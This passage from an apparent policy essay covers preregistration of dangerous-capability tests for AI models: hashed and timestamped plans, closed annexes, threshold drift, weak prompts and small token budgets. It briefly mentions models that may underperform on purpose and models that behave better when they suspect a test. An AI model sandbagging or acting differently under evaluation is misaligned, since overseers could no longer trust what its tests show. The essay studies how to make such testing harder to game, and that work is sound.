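> Results seen so far: The AI judge passed 14 of the 23. The human graders passed 11.  
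> Replacement: None before release.  
> Signed: study director.

The stop also goes onto the company's master schedule.

| Plan | Model | Test | Plan signed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CY-01 | K | Breaking into computers | 2 March | Finished 12 March, score 47; line changed 16 March |
| CY-02 | K | Phishing emails | 5 March | Stopped 18 March after 23 of 60 tasks; no replacement |

An unreliable judge is a fair reason to stop the phishing evaluation. But the human graders passed nearly half of the emails, and someone reading a report that covered only CY-01 would not know that anyone had looked at phishing. The partial result belongs in the record for the same reason that the OECD asks laboratories to mark stopped studies on their schedules.

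A stricter scheme would fix in advance the total risk of a false positive and have every attempt use up part of it, including attempts the developer never finishes. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes this for audits that check whether AI research agents have really discovered something. If a developer accepted a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model and divided it equally among five attempts, each attempt would have to meet a 1% standard, and abandoning one would not make its share available again.

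### Where to lodge the plan

All these records are on the company's computers, where staff could rewrite them. To convince an outsider that the plan hasn't been rewritten, the company has to store it somewhere outside the company's control.

| Where the plan goes | What an outsider can check later | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own files | Nothing without the company's help | Wording and date |
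| Public registry | Wording and date | Whether the test had already run |
| Hash published now, plan opened later | Wording, and the date if somebody else recorded it | Whether the company also hashed other plans |
| Copy with an outside evaluator or government institute | Whatever the holder confirms | Anything the holder may not disclose |

A registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) is the simplest choice. It stores the plan with a date and, as Carro and colleagues mention, can keep it hidden until the researchers choose to make it public. An OSF registration takes effect only when someone approves it, or automatically after 48 hours. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a study of AI systems that predict the effects of actions, lists five registrations, and OSF's log shows that one was approved after the researchers had accessed the data, which they disclosed.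 A developer that files a plan in the morning and starts testing in the afternoon could make the same mistake.

A hash lets a company commit to a plan without showing it. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, 64 in the case of the common SHA-256 formula. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that gives the same string. The company publishes the string on 2 March and the plan on release day. Anyone can then run the formula on the plan and compare the two strings. If staff had changed 44 to 50 in the meantime, the strings would not match.

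Cryptographers call this a commitment and want it to have two properties, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines. It should be binding, so that nobody can open the same commitment to two different messages, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the message. A bare hash of a short or predictable plan is not hiding. A rival who knows the company's template and lacks only the pass criterion can fill in each number from 0 to 100, hash the 101 versions and see which one matches. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, considered a related attack, which uses a ready-made list of hashed guesses, on a proposal to publish the answers to hazardous test questions only as hashes. The company can prevent such guessing by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and publishing that string along with the plan.

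The hash does not include a date. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of how AI models' behaviour drifts in long coding sessions, publishes hashes of 15 planning documents and acknowledges that these show only that the documents are unaltered. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) has a similar gap. Its logs show the first relevant AI session starting nine minutes after the researchers created the first plan, but both times come from their own computer.

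An outside timestamp can show that a file existed by a given time. Panossian used two kinds: a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time, and OpenTimestamps, which ties the hash to a block in the Bitcoin ledger and so proves that the file existed by the time of that block. The block can come too late to show that the file existed before the results. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), it came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results in three steps of the study, so the evidence for the order of events in those steps comes from the researchers' logs. Submitting the hash a day earlier would avoid this problem.

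An outsider needs to know the date of the count as well as the date of the plan. The invented company could lodge a hash of the results file as soon as the run ends, but it could also look at the scores, move the threshold and lodge the hash a week later. Start and finish dates in the plan, which the EPA and the OECD already require for GLP studies, would make such a delay visible.

Panossian went further and made it impossible to run the experiment before sealing the plan. The study randomly assigned its two kinds of instructions using a number that NIST's public randomness service published only after Panossian sealed the plan. A developer could adapt this by preparing 300 tasks and using a future public number to select the 100 that count. Staff could still run all 300 in advance, but they could not know which 100 to tune for.

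Timestamping hashes doesn't stop a company from publishing one for a plan with a threshold of 44 and another for a plan with a threshold of 50, then revealing whichever plan suits the score, or neither. The company should therefore publish each hash with the plan's number from the master schedule and a date by which it will reveal the plan, so that outsiders can count the plans still hidden.

### Plans with hazardous details

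Publishing a whole plan for a cyber or biological test would be unsafe, because the tasks may describe attacks and the prompts may show how to get past a model's refusals. Even harmless tasks need to stay secret if the company wants to reuse them, because later models could be trained on the published solutions.

Most of the plan is not hazardous, however. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of tasks, the token and tool limits, the rule for lost tasks or the pass criterion. The invented company could put these in a public part and move the tasks, solutions and prompts into a closed annex. The public part would include a hash of the annex, so nobody could swap the tasks later without the change being detectable.

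Readers would then have to trust that the annex contains a serious test, unless an outsider reads it. A hash can prove that the 100 tasks stayed the same, but a specialist at an evaluator or government institute with a copy can see that 60 of them are too hard for any model and would guarantee a low score. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a version of this for published reports, in which a developer may leave out sensitive details if it confirms that it gave them to an independent party and includes a statement from that party.

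Companies have reasons to hesitate before sharing a plan. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators could leak secrets, and that those who work for several developers could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. They suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, including non-disclosure agreements, encrypted file transfers, temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and reading rooms on the company's premises. They think such measures can probably keep the risks manageable. Sharing a plan should be easier than giving access to the model itself, which is their main subject.

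Time is the other constraint. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and another outside evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an institute received the plan before the model was ready, it could review the plan without using any of its testing time.

The agreement with the institute also has to specify what the institute may make public. At a minimum, the institute should be free to confirm when it received each version of the plan and whether the published report matches the last version it received before the count. Under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, it could know that the line had moved from 44 to 50 after the score came in but be unable to tell anyone.

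## Would such records expose changes to prompts, elicitation effort or pass criteria?

In the invented plan CY-01, a reader can quickly see that the company set a threshold of 44 on 2 March and raised it to 50 on 16 March, after the model scored 47 on 12 March. The company could have cleared the same model less visibly by wording the threshold loosely, signing a plan with a weak prompt in it, or allowing the model too few tokens, and then following the plan exactly.

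### Pass criteria

Within a single test, a change to the pass criterion is the easiest to detect, because the criterion is one number with one date. If an outsider holds a copy of the plan, and staff change the criterion from 44 to 50, their version will no longer match the outsider's.

This protection disappears if the criterion is a vague phrase. Suppose the plan had cleared any model that does no better than a typical security student. The 12 students averaged 44, and say the best of them scored 58. A model that scores 47 has beaten the average student but not the best one, so staff could call it typical or call it a fail, depending on whether they want to release it, and neither reading would require an amendment. Most developers define their danger thresholds in words like these, so a company could change its interpretation of a threshold without recording anything in the log.

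A company can also move the pass line between tests. Suppose it raises the line in its safety framework from 44 to 50 in April and signs the plan for its next model, L, in May. Model L scores 48 and passes, though it would have failed under the old line. Neither its plan nor the plan for the previous model, K, was amended, so neither log records the change. Something similar could have happened in February 2026, when Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research and, later that month, replaced the threshold. Any test plan signed after that would have matched the new wording without an amendment.

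A framework's changelog records such a change, but readers also need to know whether it affected a decision. A simple rule would require the company to report the verdict under both the old and new criteria for the first model tested after a change. Model L, which scored 48, fails under the old limit of 44 and passes under the new limit of 50. This takes almost no extra work when only the limit has changed. If the company has also replaced the test, it has to run the old one once more.

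Small changes to the pass line are harder to notice. A company that raises its line by three for each of three successive models, from 44 to 53, may have a decent reason every time. But if a model has an independent 50% chance of solving each task, its chance of passing rises from 14% under a line of 44 to 76% under a line of 53. A column for the line on the company's master schedule would make the drift obvious.

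### Prompts

If a plan contains the full text of a prompt, software can detect any later change to it, even a changed comma. Gringras had registered a test with no system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before a user's question), but the actual runs began with "You are a helpful AI assistant." The paper's table of departures lists the difference. Without the registered plan, a reader would probably have assumed that sentence was a harmless default. A second run without it would be needed to find out whether it affected the results.

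Staff can keep the prompt the same and still test a weaker model. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same model with a lower limit on input length or in compressed form, and that these differences are hard to detect from overall scores. A plan that fixes the prompt should therefore also fix the provider and its settings.

The bigger gap lies before registration, when researchers can choose a design to register because it is likely to produce the result they want. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking" in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*. Maziarz is writing about academics, who want results that differ from the published ones. Their findings often depend on small design choices, so even a perfectly detailed and followed plan would not prevent pre-hacking.

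In a danger test, a low score is the desired result. Suppose staff try ten prompts on the tuning tasks, and the model succeeds 50% of the time with the best prompt and 40% with the worst. They put the worst prompt in the plan, sign it and run the counted tasks exactly as planned. The model has an 82% chance of scoring 44 or less with that prompt, compared with 14% with the best one.

Vaccaro's template would have the team disclose that it tried ten prompts. That number helps readers of a capability benchmark allow for luck, but it could mislead readers of a danger test, because trying ten prompts looks thorough even if the team used a weak one in the counted run. A danger test plan also needs the tuning score of every prompt and a rule that the counted run uses the highest-scoring one. An outsider could then check the choice by comparing the scores.

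The team could still leave some versions out of the list. NAAIMES recommends labelling every log by the purpose of the run, such as debugging, tuning or final test, so anyone with access to the logs could count the tuning runs and compare the total with the plan. This would catch accidental omissions and casual cheating, but a determined team could do its searching on other tasks or an earlier model and call it ordinary development.

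Reuel and colleagues would start the record earlier, by asking whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before anyone built the evaluation. That point is hard to identify for a developer that tests its models all the time. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, noticed the same difficulty in natural language processing (NLP). A clinical trial has an obvious deadline for registration, just before the first patient is treated, but research that keeps reusing the same data does not.

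### Elicitation effort

A plan can also require too little effort from the start. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an extreme case involving SecEval, a set of multiple-choice questions about computer security that allows five tokens per answer. The researchers used GPT-5.4 through a service that rejects requests for fewer than 16 tokens, so all 2,189 questions returned an error message. The scoring script searched those messages for the letters A to D, found a few, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

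A deviation log would not expose a token budget that was too small from the start. An evaluator who had registered a limit of five tokens and kept to it would have had no deviation to report, though nobody would believe the score of 0.3%, since random guessing does better. A less extreme limit can produce a low score that people do believe. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, whereas AISI's earlier estimates of cyber ability, on narrower tasks, used a limit of 2.5 million. Under a plan with that limit, every model would have failed to finish the attack, and the log would have shown no deviations.

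The right token budget also changes from one model to the next. In AISI's tests, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a company that reuses last year's plan unchanged tests each new model less thoroughly than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets and comparing generations of models at the same budgets. A company could do this by running last year's budget for comparison and a larger one for the decision.

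Sticking to the plan can also do harm. Suppose that halfway through the counted run, an engineer realises the model would do much better if it could keep notes between steps, which the plan doesn't provide for. A psychologist could finish the study as planned and try the new idea in the next one, but a developer that did the same and released the model in the meantime might be releasing one that its own staff had reason to think was dangerous.

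In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues call a registered plan "a plan, not a prison" and tell researchers to depart from it when doing so improves the work, as long as they disclose the change. Two of the group worked for the Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF registry. Maziarz reports an opposing argument by Rubin, that registration helps readers judge the severity of a test only if researchers may not deviate from the plan at all.

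I think danger tests mostly escape this dispute.

If an evaluation is testing the claim that a model can't do a task, letting the model keep notes makes the test stricter, while cutting its token limit makes it weaker. Staff could therefore be allowed to raise the elicitation effort at any time if they log the change, but to lower it only through an amendment signed before the counted run.

Such a rule would sit alongside a minimum budget and a stated stopping rule, and each of the three has weaknesses.

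An auditor can check a minimum budget against computing records and timesheets, but the 60 staff hours in plan CY-01 could still be badly spent. Barnett and Thiergart treat adequate elicitation as an assumption that developers should state, justify and submit to outside experts, and they would not let a company argue that its model is safe without that justification. They think the assumption may be defensible when the worry is misuse by people, since testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without refusal training. They see no current way to defend the assumption when the worry is a model acting on its own, because the model might underperform on purpose.

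The minimum token limit can at least be based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. According to AISI, the tokens needed rise with that time, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A reviewer could compare the proposed limit with the longest task before anyone runs the test. This guide is rough and may date quickly. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time within 2.5 million tokens on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, which would take a person up to 12 hours.

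Stopping an evaluation when doubling the token budget no longer raises the score can end it too early. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), going from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to one model's score on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, so this rule would have ended the test there. But some of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only after 10 million tokens or more. A tenfold increase would be a better check. Staff should also log which limit ended each failed attempt because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, a score can level off when the model runs out of turns or time rather than reaching the limit of its ability.

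Tests need a separate stopping rule for rare successes. A model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts has an 82% chance of failing 20 times in a row and a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents software that ends a test once the estimated score is steady enough. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the remaining uncertainty by five before deciding whether to stop, so the test runs longer.

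Letting staff freely increase elicitation effort can also cause the opposite error, where a harmless model is held back. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40%, below the line of 44. With one run, the chance of holding it back by bad luck is about 18%. If staff run the same setup five times and count the highest score, the chance rises to 63%, and a company that keeps holding back harmless models will soon look for a way around the rule. An increase should therefore give the model more to work with, such as tokens or tools, and staff should average repeated runs of the same setup.

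Readers of today's system cards can't see changes to prompts, elicitation effort or pass criteria. According to *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, OpenAI's cards for the GPT-5 series score Cybench by the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, estimated from 16 attempts, and Anthropic lets its models reason at length before answering. Under OpenAI's method, a task that a model solves one time in ten gets a score of 72%. This favors the model, which is appropriate when testing for dangerous capabilities. But *CT0* also found that the cards omit the token and turn limits and the scaffold, so a company could reduce its elicitation effort between cards without readers noticing.

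### What a record needs before it exposes anything

These cases suggest that such records would expose changes only under four conditions. The plan must predate the results and be specific enough for a departure to show. The records must cover every test that staff began, and someone able to act must compare the plan with the report.

Writing a specific plan is hard. Maziarz cites a simulation in which five flexible choices in analysing a psychology experiment raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to more than 60%. Maziarz also cites observers of a registered clinical trial in the Netherlands, who found that the researchers made some decisions without considering alternatives. People can't register a choice they don't know they are making. AI testers have an advantage because a locked copy of the code and settings also preserves defaults that nobody thought about.

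A dated plan would have shown whether OpenAI rewrote the ProtocolQA questions before or after the results. If the rewrite came after, a list of every test started would have shown any score on the original questions.

Meta tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena. It could have registered a plan for the variant whose score it published, followed that plan and reported the score truthfully, and readers would still not have learned of the others. Only a full list of the variants tested exposes this kind of selection. LMArena had such a list because it ran the votes, but its rules allowed the practice, so it had no breach to act on. System cards leave the same gap. Carro and colleagues found that the recent cards from some of the largest developers contain very little information about whether a company also ran benchmarks that it didn't report.

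Anthropic disclosed that some tests had omitted elicitation techniques, but it did not name the tests. If each plan had listed the techniques staff had to use, every omission would have been a deviation tied to a particular test and model. An outsider with a copy of the records could then have asked for a rerun.

Hardly anyone is in a position to ask this question. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like access, but disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

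New state laws may change this. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires large developers to have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited every year from 2028. California set up a scheme in September 2026 to approve verification organisations, but developers don't have to use them. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a bill in the US Congress that would require an assessment every six months. A yearly auditor will arrive after many of the releases in question, but could still ask for the signed plans and the list of tests, if the company has kept any. Having both documents doesn't guarantee corrections, though. The medical journals in the COMPare study could compare every plan with its paper, and they formally corrected one trial out of 58.

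### Objections

Good records can't fix a badly conceived test. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) rejects the claims that registration solves statistical problems and that it prompts researchers to think harder about their theories. It argues that a statistical test is informative only if it matches the theory behind it, and that a registered plan does little to improve that match. The blog post *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020) gives an example. Researchers registered a study of whether everyday exposure to inequality makes people less willing to support redistribution in public. The result was the opposite of the prediction, in a pattern that looked like noise, and the theory was too weak for anyone to learn much from it.

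A danger test also rests on a theory, that a model which fails the proxy tasks can't do the real harm. If the 100 cyber tasks have little to do with breaking into a power grid, even a perfect log won't fix that. The objection is right about this, and a reply published by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet accepted the general point that applied work is only as good as the theories beneath it. But even if the tasks were poorly chosen, a record can still show that a threshold moved from 44 to 50 after the score came in. There is also some evidence that planning changes how people work. The registered psychology studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined had no fewer positive results than the others, but they more often included a calculation of how many participants the study needed.

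The debate over preregistration in language research raises a problem that bears directly on danger tests. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) argued for registering studies and having reviewers approve the plans. Søgaard and colleagues answered with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who is in favour, and Socart, who has doubts. Socart points out that negative claims need far more evidence than positive ones. One good result is enough to show that a technique can help, but a researcher would have to try every version on every dataset to show that it never helps.

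The claim that a model can't break into computers is hard to support, because one successful prompt refutes it and failure with one registered prompt is only weak evidence for it. A test with a single fixed setup is therefore poor evidence of safety, however faithfully staff follow the plan. Vaccaro's partial answer is to register a range of prompts and settings along with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the worst case. For a danger test, the worst case is the setup with the highest average score. Even then, the company has shown only that the model failed under the listed conditions, but readers can judge whether an attacker would be likely to go beyond them.

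Søgaard and colleagues concluded that registration should be limited to research where society can tolerate little risk, such as medical and legal decision systems. Tests for dangerous abilities belong in that group. They also thought that most language research needs registration less than medicine does, because it is open enough for others to repeat experiments and correct mistakes quickly. That reason doesn't apply to tests on an unreleased model that lacks refusal training, because outsiders can't repeat them.

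A red-teaming plan cannot list the attacks in advance, because red teamers look for ways to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards and follow up whatever looks promising. NAAIMES leaves this work out of its guidance. A plan can still specify how many people will try, with what skills and access, for how many hours, and what will count as a successful attack. The hours matter because a team's failure to find a successful attack tells us more after 400 hours than after 10. A record of these conditions would expose a company that cut the hours, but not a team that avoided the most promising attacks.

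If a model behaves better when it suspects an evaluation, testers have to keep changing the setting, because the model may have learned to spot a method fixed months earlier. The plan can specify in advance what will trigger a change. Under one rule in Vaccaro's staged plans, the researcher gives the model 500 more tokens of context if it gets less than 20% right in a pilot. A danger test plan could similarly require staff to rebuild the setting and repeat the run if the model mentions being tested in more than, say, 5% of transcripts, and to report both scores. However, this trigger depends on what the model writes, and NAAIMES cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Methods for measuring this are still at the research stage.

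The last objection is that the records will become a bureaucratic burden. Socart compares registration to the forms for conference submissions, which grow longer every year until they hide more than they reveal, and predicts that the burden will fall mainly on honest people. NAAIMES asks evaluators to write down what they changed, why, and how it affected the results for every round of tuning. Trying ten prompts at three budgets makes 30 entries for one test, often in the hurried last weeks before a release. Software can record the change, the time and the scores, so staff only need to write the reasons.

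Somebody also has to read the entries. Gringras and Salahshoor describe their main departures in the paper and keep the smaller ones in a time-stamped register, which readers can request. This keeps the paper readable, but it lets the researchers decide which departures are small. For a danger test, staff could sort changes by timestamp instead. Any change made after they saw the first counted score would go into the published report, however minor it seemed, and the rest could stay in the archive for an auditor.
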